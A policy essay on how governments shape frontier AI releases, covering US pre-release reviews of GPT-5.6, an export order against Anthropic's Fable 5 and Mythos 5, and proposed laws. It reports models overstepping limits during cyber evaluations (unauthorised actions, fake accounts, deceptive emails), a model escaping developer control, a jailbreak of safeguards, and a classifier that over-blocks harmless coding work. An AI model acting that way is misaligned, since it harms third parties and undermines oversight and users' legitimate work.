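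The threshold is based on hacking tests, unlike those in most AI laws. California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. A developer can work out how much computing a model will use before training starts. Hacking tests are better at identifying dangerous models, since a small model can be good at hacking, but a developer can't predict the result and may never see the tests. The developer has to ask the government whether its model is covered, and the director of the NSA decides.

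Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts one reason for classifying the tests, that they could show an adversary which attacks the government can detect. She objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. As a result, nobody outside the process can check whether the NSA treats two similar models alike.

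### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI finished GPT-5.6 before the government had completed its framework. The company had been showing the model to officials for about a month, and Sam Altman had met with the White House about it in early June. The June 12 order against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 then showed OpenAI how badly a disagreement with the government could end.

On June 24 Altman discussed the model with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. By the next day, journalists had learned that two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, had asked OpenAI to limit the launch to government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump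 administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. A source told Axios that officials had intervened because the model's capabilities were "Mythos-like".

The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. Axios reports in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* that OpenAI had known it might have to stagger the launch but hadn't expected the government to approve each customer. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that the company submitted names and officials responded to them. OpenAI didn't publish the list.

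OpenAI complied and objected on the same day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it argued that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. OpenAI had accepted the process as the surest way to a broad release within weeks. According to TechCentral, Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he didn't like "the government picking the customers".

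OpenAI then sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions, according to Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that the administration approved a broad launch on July 7. On July 9, 13 days after the preview began, OpenAI released all three versions of the model to the public, and the government stopped vetting OpenAI's customers. Neither side announced any other conditions on the approval.

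### What the delay changed

Before the government's request, OpenAI was preparing a launch that it might have staggered in some way. Afterwards, it gave the model to about 20 approved companies and made everyone else wait. OpenAI's own announcement attributed the limited preview to the request, which leaves little doubt about the reason. The evidence for the White House's objection to the Mythos expansion that spring is much weaker.

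OpenAI might have released GPT-5.6 to a small group first even if nobody had asked it to. Its tests had put the model below the "critical" level for hacking in its safety framework, but the company acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people might use a model, and it gave this uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. Without the request, though, it almost certainly wouldn't have let officials approve the group's members one by one.

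The delay may have changed the model as well as its release date. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with the government, but Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Some of the changes may have loosened the model's safeguards, since OpenAI had planned to use the preview to find and remove unnecessary blocks on legitimate work. Comparing the preview's system card with later documents might reveal some changes, but not whether officials had asked for them.

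The approved companies also had almost two weeks to look for flaws in their own software before attackers could use the same model. This could help substantially if the companies maintain widely used software or run hospitals and power grids. Because the list of companies is secret, outsiders can't tell whether they do.

On July 7, the day the administration approved GPT-5.6, OpenAI resumed the internal cyber evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. There is no public evidence that the officials reviewing GPT-5.6 knew the company was losing control of another model. A government that reviews models only at launch can miss problems like this.

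The restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days, but officials continued to approve customers after it ended. Government records from as late as September 17 name partners whom officials had cleared for early access to a model. The request clearly affected the release date and the first customers, and it had a longer-lasting effect on how the government handles new models. Its effect on the safeguards is unknown.

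### The unpublished framework

The White House finished its framework by the August 1 deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On August 4 officials went through the final version with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reports that uninvited companies and the public learned nothing about it.

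Outsiders know the framework's contents only from leaks. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security, but a person familiar with the briefing said it didn't clearly define either condition. Developers are supposed to submit a model when it is almost ready to launch, so the government tests something close to the finished product, but the developer has little time to fix a serious problem. A mix of officials runs the review instead of a single agency.

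The government also keeps submitted models in a high-security environment and logs access to them. Employees, apparently including the developer's own, may face limits on using a model during the review. If the limits do apply to the developer's staff, the framework would restrict internal use of an unreleased model, which few other rules do. Such a restriction might have helped in July, although the 30 days begin only when a developer decides that a model is nearly ready.

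The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, which is odd because testing before release matters most for models that can't be withdrawn afterward. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot probably wouldn't have submitted their models anyway, and CAISI can download and test those once they are public. But officials could have asked American developers of open-weight models to take part. Some of these developers may welcome the lighter treatment. Others worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

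Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of power in the presidency, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the government was deciding which companies could release their products and which customers could use them, without any oversight from Congress. Protect Democracy and the administration reached an agreement in September, and the nonprofit narrowed its request to four kinds of records. The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the administration still declined to produce the key documents.

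The refusal, dated October 30, came with an index of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index's 30 entries, which total 60 pages. One is the seven-page framework itself, and another is a draft of the executive order that discusses legal authority. The other 28 are nearly all emails telling developers which partners the government had cleared. The earliest email dates from June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview. According to the government, the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. The index therefore confirms that officials were approving particular customers both before the framework existed and after.

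The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified national security information. But in August, a White House official defending the secrecy had told Axios that just because things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the framework later, or the remark may have been careless. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by early November.

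### Britain's access to American models

AISI depends on American companies for most of the models it tests. On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting AISI test it first. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same week, after AISI had tested it.

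Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials test new models before AISI did. The request came from the National Cyber Director's office, one of the two offices that had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. If that is true, American officials must have either finished with GPT-6 Astra before AISI got it or made an exception.

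Making AISI wait for access can have the same effect as refusing it, because findings that arrive after a launch can't affect the release decision. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna came out on September 22.

The American government reversed its position in October, according to the Telegraph (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). On October 12 Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest models. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives to talk, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

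The announcement did not fully settle whether AISI would have access to new models. The only new model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, but reports of the September request had mentioned only OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan said he was confident AISI could test the latest models, but added that a country using someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". In practice, AISI needs permission from both the developer and Washington, and either can withdraw it before the next launch.

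### CAISI's money, leaders and reports

The American institute, CAISI, has a stronger claim than AISI to see these models first, but less money to test them. It has about $15 million for the year, including part of a loan from a federal technology fund. AISI has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. A bill in Congress would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told him that experts are hard to recruit because private companies pay much more (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

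Government testers can face a heavy workload. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released five new models: Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If each had undergone government testing for the full 30 days before its launch, American testers would have had all five at once from August 23 to September 1. Google, Meta and xAI could have added more models.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026, the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. The institute still had no permanent leader in November.

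CAISI also stopped publishing assessments of models after the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials told it in June to halt them while agencies carried out the executive order. It had not resumed by November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), although the framework had been ready for three months. During the halt, outsiders could read AISI's findings about American models but no new findings from the American government.

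By October the administration had renamed the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It also planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions. In November, PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the administration had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office.

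The White House has a point about coordination. Transformer found that CAISI tested models and answered technical questions but had only a marginal role in the decisions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. A group of senior officials and advisers, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, had much more influence. Testers who work near this group might find it easier to get a warning heard.

But the same arrangement makes it easier for political staff to influence a finding before anyone else sees it. Informal reporting is especially risky because it may leave no record of who asked for what. According to several reports, Burns lost his job partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, so CAISI's staff have reason to wonder what would happen if they cleared a model from a company the president dislikes, or warned about one from a company he favours.

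### Expertise and pressure

The best reason to involve a government is that some tests require secret information. A private evaluator can test whether a model will explain how to build a nuclear weapon, but may not be able to tell whether the explanation is right. An intelligence agency can compare an attack devised by a model with attacks that foreign spies have used. A government can also act on what it learns, for example by repairing its own systems before the model is released.

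Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy by arguing that nobody can certify a model as safe yet, so the main value of early access is to give the government a head start in cyber defence and attack, which it would want to keep private. This is a reasonable case for secret tests but a weak one for hiding the rules on who submits a model, how long a review lasts and who can ask for a delay, since knowing them would not help a hacker.

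An agency that breaks into foreign computers has a conflict of interest when it tests a powerful hacking model, because it may want the model for itself and may want others to get it later. If the agency asks for a delay, the developer can't easily tell whether it did so because the model is dangerous or because the agency wants to use it first.

Government testing can itself cause harm. In July 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations run by AISI, Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These included creating fake accounts and sending deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. It reported the problem publicly and began building better controls. If the same thing happened at an institute that doesn't publish, the public might never find out.

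Critics doubt that reviews like the one for GPT-5.6 are really voluntary. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, and no law required it, but it received the request less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic. Even if officials never mention that order, a company may consider the risk of receiving one itself. If it thinks an order would take its model off the market for ten weeks, accepting a two-week delay means less expected time lost whenever it puts the chance of an order above one in five.

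An informal request is quick, and OpenAI could criticise this one in public and still release the model two weeks later. An order would probably have been harder to reverse. But a company can ask a court to review an order, and it has little to appeal against if it has agreed to a request. Customers whom the officials reject may also never learn that they were considered.

OpenAI has lobbied for CAISI to keep its power and get more resources. This is probably a sign both that the institute does good work and that developers would rather deal with engineers they know than with security agencies that might slow a launch. AISI is currently the better institute for an outsider with evidence about a model to approach, because it has more staff and publishes more. CAISI is also worth approaching when the evidence concerns national security, because it is closer to the people who can delay an American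 release.

### Terms to settle before a review

Most of the disputes over GPT-5.6 arose because nobody had agreed on the rules beforehand. A 30-day review could follow a calendar like this one:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer provides the launch candidate, with and without safeguards, and describes who will get it first |
| 10 | The institute sends its first findings to the developer, and allied institutes get access |
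| 20 | The institute delivers its results; any official who wants a delay asks for it in writing, identifies the finding behind it and says what would resolve it |
| 27 | The institute finishes retesting the developer's fixes |
| 30 | The review ends, and the developer may release the model unless the government uses a legal power to stop it |
| 60 | The institute publishes how long it tested the model, whether anyone asked for a delay and what the developer changed |

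The deadline on day 30 prevents officials from blocking a launch by not replying. If they have found something serious, they can act under a law, and the developer can challenge them in court. The written request on day 20 would have shown which of OpenAI's "many changes" the government wanted. Parts of the request may have to remain classified, but it would still leave a record that a judge or a congressional committee can later demand.

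The agreement should have a separate rule for early customers. It should list the conditions they have to meet, such as running critical infrastructure or passing a security check, and let the developer choose from those that qualify. If officials reject a customer, they should give the developer a reason and let someone outside their office review the decision. This would address Altman's objection while still giving defenders a head start.

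The agreement should also limit what the government may do with the model. Testers shouldn't use it in intelligence operations during the review, or pass the developer's methods to a competitor that sells to the government. They should run dangerous tests on isolated systems, and both sides should know in advance who will inform the victims if a model gets out. The same schedule should apply to open-weight models.

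An agreement also has to hold when personnel change. It could require 90 days' notice before either side withdraws, and let the institute publish its summary without clearance from political staff. Giving the institute's director a fixed term, with dismissal only for misconduct, would also help, but only Congress can make that protection secure. Britain should ask to have its place in the calendar put in writing, because ministers negotiated the access it regained in October and other ministers may have to negotiate it again.

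## Laws and government orders

A developer can withdraw from a voluntary review, but it must obey a law unless it leaves the market. Governments have three main legal tools for influencing releases. A *publishing duty* requires a developer to disclose its safety policy, test results or accidents, but lets it decide whether to launch. A *release condition* is something the developer must do before launch, such as registering with a regulator. An *order* requires one company to change, limit or withdraw one model.

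Requirements to publish information are the easiest for legislators to pass because they place little burden on companies. Conditions on releasing a model have more effect but are harder to write, since legislators have to decide years in advance what will make a model dangerous. Government orders are the quickest option, provided a law already allows them.

### Publishing duties in Europe and the American states

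The EU's AI Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe to document the model and summarise its training data, among other things. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce severe risks, protect the parameters from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require companies to get official approval before they launch a model.

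A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time the model launches. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

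California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days.

| Law | Whom the main safety duties cover | In force | Maximum penalty |
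|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ computing operations | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026; older models have until August 2027 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
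| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| China's generative AI measures | Public services that could influence opinion | August 2023 | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

The maximum European fine for a company with $70 billion in annual revenue would be $2.1 billion, or 2,100 times California's maximum for one violation. Besides requiring developers to publish information, the AI Act lets the Commission order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Outsiders can try to start this process. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and companies that build products on a model can file a complaint.

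In California, an outsider's best approach is to compare a developer's actions with its framework and report any mismatch to the state's attorney general, who enforces SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made such a comparison in February 2026 and accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for a model so good at hacking. The framework was vague enough for OpenAI to dispute this. The company replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if the model could also act independently for long periods. The model stayed on the market.

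Developers can also write the document the law requires separately from the policy they actually use. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as a sign that companies will submit one version for the law and keep another "for real". A company can have innocent reasons for writing two documents, since its lawyers will want to promise only what it is certain to do, but then only the weaker promise is enforceable.

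### Products that reached Europe late

European regulators have delayed some AI products, mostly under privacy law. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator complained that it hadn't received enough information. Google launched it there a month later with more privacy controls. Italy's regulator had acted more forcefully that March, ordering OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for four weeks while it added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

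Other companies chose to hold products back. In 2024 Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe after the Irish regulator asked it not to train on Europeans' posts, and released a limited version there in March 2025. It also withheld image-processing models from European users, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple delayed its AI features in Europe because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and brought them to iPhones there in April 2025.

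The evidence is strongest for Bard and for ChatGPT in Italy, because in both cases a regulator objected, the company changed the product, and the product then launched or returned. Meta and Apple were lobbying against European rules at the time, so their explanations deserve more suspicion. These cases show that European law can delay a product, but they provide little evidence about the AI Act itself, because they all came before its duties for general-purpose models applied.

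### Registration in China

China has the clearest rule in force on what developers must do before release. Before a company can offer the mainland public a chatbot or similar service that could influence opinion, it must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 services.

A technical standard from 2024 specifies what the assessment involves. The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions and checks a sample of the answers, at least 90% of which must be acceptable. It also prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse nearly everything.

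Registration has affected when companies release products. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but at first limited it to invited users. After the regulator approved the service, Baidu opened it to everyone on August 31, two weeks after the measures took effect. Several other Chinese developers launched chatbots the same day.

China's pre-launch test for AI services is a poor model for preventing catastrophes, because many of the required questions concern political content that the government wants to suppress. It also covers services offered in mainland China, but not research or products sold only abroad. But it shows that a state can make hundreds of AI services pass a test before launch. A release condition elsewhere could include the same limit on wrongful refusals without the censorship.

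### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went only to vetted security partners. In the weeks before the public release, the American and British governments, private groups and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

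Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a narrower way past the safeguards and told Anthropic about it. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers.

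The next day officials demanded that Anthropic fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

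Anthropic's engineers met officials in Washington, but by June 16 the talks had reached an impasse. By then, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had asked the government to lift the restrictions, Dawn reports. On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

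The order clearly caused the shutdown. It took effect about a day after Jassy spoke to Bessent, faster than any other outside intervention described so far. But Jassy had exceptional access, and a university researcher with the same finding would probably have had to send it to Anthropic or a government testing institute and wait.

### The government's reasons

The Commerce Department didn't publish the letter, and the people explaining it gave different reasons. In the copy seen by Reuters, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. But Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that he gave no basis for believing the restrictions were necessary.

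An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the reported jailbreak had alarmed the government, which had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. That reason for delay applies to any model that is very good at hacking, however good its safeguards are.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Several sources said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the June 2 executive order, which set up voluntary reviews. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything and said the first call had contained no details, only a request to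 withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes. Both sides agree that officials made a request before issuing the export-control order, but they disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, gave the fullest on-the-record explanation of the decision at a House hearing in July. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a member of Congress asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, S&P Global (2026) reports. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the department issued the order because of weakness in safeguards that its own testers thought were strong.

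Distrust of Anthropic probably contributed to the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company had given officials a list of 111 organisations due to get access to Mythos, and later told them it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company at the government's request. The National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out, so the Amazon finding may have affected when the order was issued more than whether it was issued. The administration had also quarrelled with Anthropic over military uses of its models, so a political motive is hard to rule out.

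### A stricter filter and four commitments

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour that Amazon had reported. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks over 99% of attempts. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8.

The classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests that come up in ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but gave no figure. Fable 5 already had an unusually wide *safety margin*: its filters deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. The even wider margin inconveniences programmers, including those trying to fix the sort of flaws that worried the government.

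Anthropic also repeated the work in Amazon's report with other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and the government had the report and could have repeated the test. No public evidence contradicts Anthropic's result. Shutting off Fable 5 therefore probably denied attackers very little of what was in the report, although it did remove a model that might have had other, undiscovered weaknesses.

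Anthropic made four commitments when it announced the return of the models:

- to give government partners earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with its own engineers to help test them;
- to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and share the new safeguards for testing;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work with the government and other developers on a shared, voluntary standard.

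It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. With an agreed scale, officials could have told the company in advance which score would lead to an order.

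Amazon had reported the flaw to Anthropic before the government became involved, so the company would probably have fixed it anyway. The order may have made the fix faster and stricter, but it probably had more effect on the terms of later releases. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process.

### Speed against evidence, notice and appeal

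The best defence of the order is that officials couldn't know on June 12 how serious the jailbreak was. If Fable 5 could have helped a foreign intelligence service break into banks or power grids, a week of hearings would have given that service time to do so. Officials can turn a hosted model back on after a mistaken order, but a successful attack is irreversible.

This argument depends heavily on how long the order lasts, and the June order had no end date. Suppose, using invented figures, that shutting off a model costs its users and developer $50 million a day, and that it would prevent a $5 billion attack if the officials' fears are justified. A five-day order costs $250 million, so it is worthwhile if the chance that those fears are justified is above 5%. A 45-day order costs $2.25 billion, so the chance must be above 45%. Weak evidence can therefore justify a brief shutdown, but officials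 should need much better evidence to extend it.

Its legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce sent what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department often uses such letters to control sales of chip technology to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains, but had never restricted anything this broadly with one. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several other novelties:

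- The letter treated a model as controlled technology, where a Biden-era rule had covered only its parameters.
- It treated remote use of a model as an export, although three published opinions from BIS indicate that using software over the internet generally isn't one. A bill to give the bureau that power was still before Congress.
- It relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to impose a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

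Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. A stronger objection is that the government treated similar models differently. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that GPT-5.5 remained on sale without controls even though the same technique worked on it. A regulator can reasonably start with one company, but it should be able to explain why it did not restrict the others.

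On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick twelve questions about the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They asked when officials had first told Anthropic of their concerns, whether the company had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what it had to do to get the controls lifted. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the consultation process that the export control law requires for emerging technologies. Kessler said in July that other departments had not conducted a review and that none was required.

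Legion, an Anthropic customer that makes litigation software, was the first to challenge the order in court. It has employees in Canada and lost access to Fable 5. It sued on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), and argued that Commerce had exceeded its legal powers. This argument was sensible because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. The government lifted the controls a week later, which probably left the court little to decide.

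Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The administration later moved further from general rules. In November, BIS formally removed the Biden-era control on the parameters of advanced models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule had covered every developer, but the administration never enforced it. Officials who want to restrict a model quickly may therefore send another private letter.

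### Three proposals for federal law

The *FRONTIER Act* is the most detailed of the bills that would replace such letters with a legal procedure. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year. Very large developers would also need a licensed assessor to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. If the assessor thought a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary.

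The secretary could then order a developer to stop offering, training or even internally using the model. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyber weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
2. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
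3. A provisional order takes effect, which states the reasons for it and the conditions for lifting it. It lasts at most 45 days.
4. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The secretary has to decide within 30 days of the request, share the evidence and show that it supports the order.
5. A final order needs a full written finding. It lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a new finding.
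6. The developer can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington.

The bill would have fixed most of the procedural problems of June. Anthropic would have received written reasons, the evidence and a list of what it had to do. But it might not have got its model back any sooner. If it had requested a hearing on June 12, the secretary could have taken until July 12 to decide, 11 days after Fable 5 actually returned. A separate application to lift the order would have brought an answer within 14 days. Legion would have been worse off, because the bill gives customers no hearing and keeps nearly all challenges out of court until there is a final order.

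The bill also would not clearly prevent another letter like Lutnick's. Its procedure would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). But Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, and a later secretary could argue that the bill doesn't cover orders issued for that reason. A drafter could prevent this by applying the procedure to any order that takes a model away from the public.

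Another weakness is that the bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, dangerous models could fall below the threshold. The standard for adequate safeguards is also generous. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer could justify a considerable risk by forecasting large enough benefits, such as new medicines.

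On November 30, Amodei (2026) proposed stronger release conditions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams lists the conditions in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Developers would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the government could block it. Each company would also have to admit embedded assessors, and to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

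Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. He worries that if each model speeds up work on the next, people will have too little time to study any of them. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety research.

Suppose a developer needs 120 days to build each new model once it is allowed to use the previous one. It could complete about 2.7 generations a year with a 14-day wait and about 1.7 with a 90-day wait. The real slowdown would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models in the meantime. The wait alone wouldn't delay a launch, since the company could sell a model to customers before its own researchers were allowed to use it.

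Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published on October 7, is closest to an ordinary product safety law. The standards agency NIST would write safety standards for models that could cause catastrophic harm, and independent auditors would check that each covered model met them before its release, MeriTalk reports. Cantwell also wants government and outside experts to continue testing models after release.

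| | FRONTIER Act | Amodei's proposal | Cantwell's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed before release | A published framework and risk report, but no approval | Risk assessment and independent testing | An audit against federal standards |
| Power to stop a model | Commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | Government, if testing finds the model unsafe | Unclear |
| State safety laws | Blocks new state duties on the same subjects | Mostly leaves states free to go further | Unclear |
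| Form | A bill with full legal text | An outline in an essay | An outline in six parts |

Cantwell's proposal would affect ordinary launches the most, if Congress gave the standards legal force. The FRONTIER Act would matter mainly in an emergency. Its maximum fine for disobeying an order is $10 million per violation per day, or about 5% of daily revenue for a company with annual revenue of $70 billion. But deliberate violations would also be crimes.

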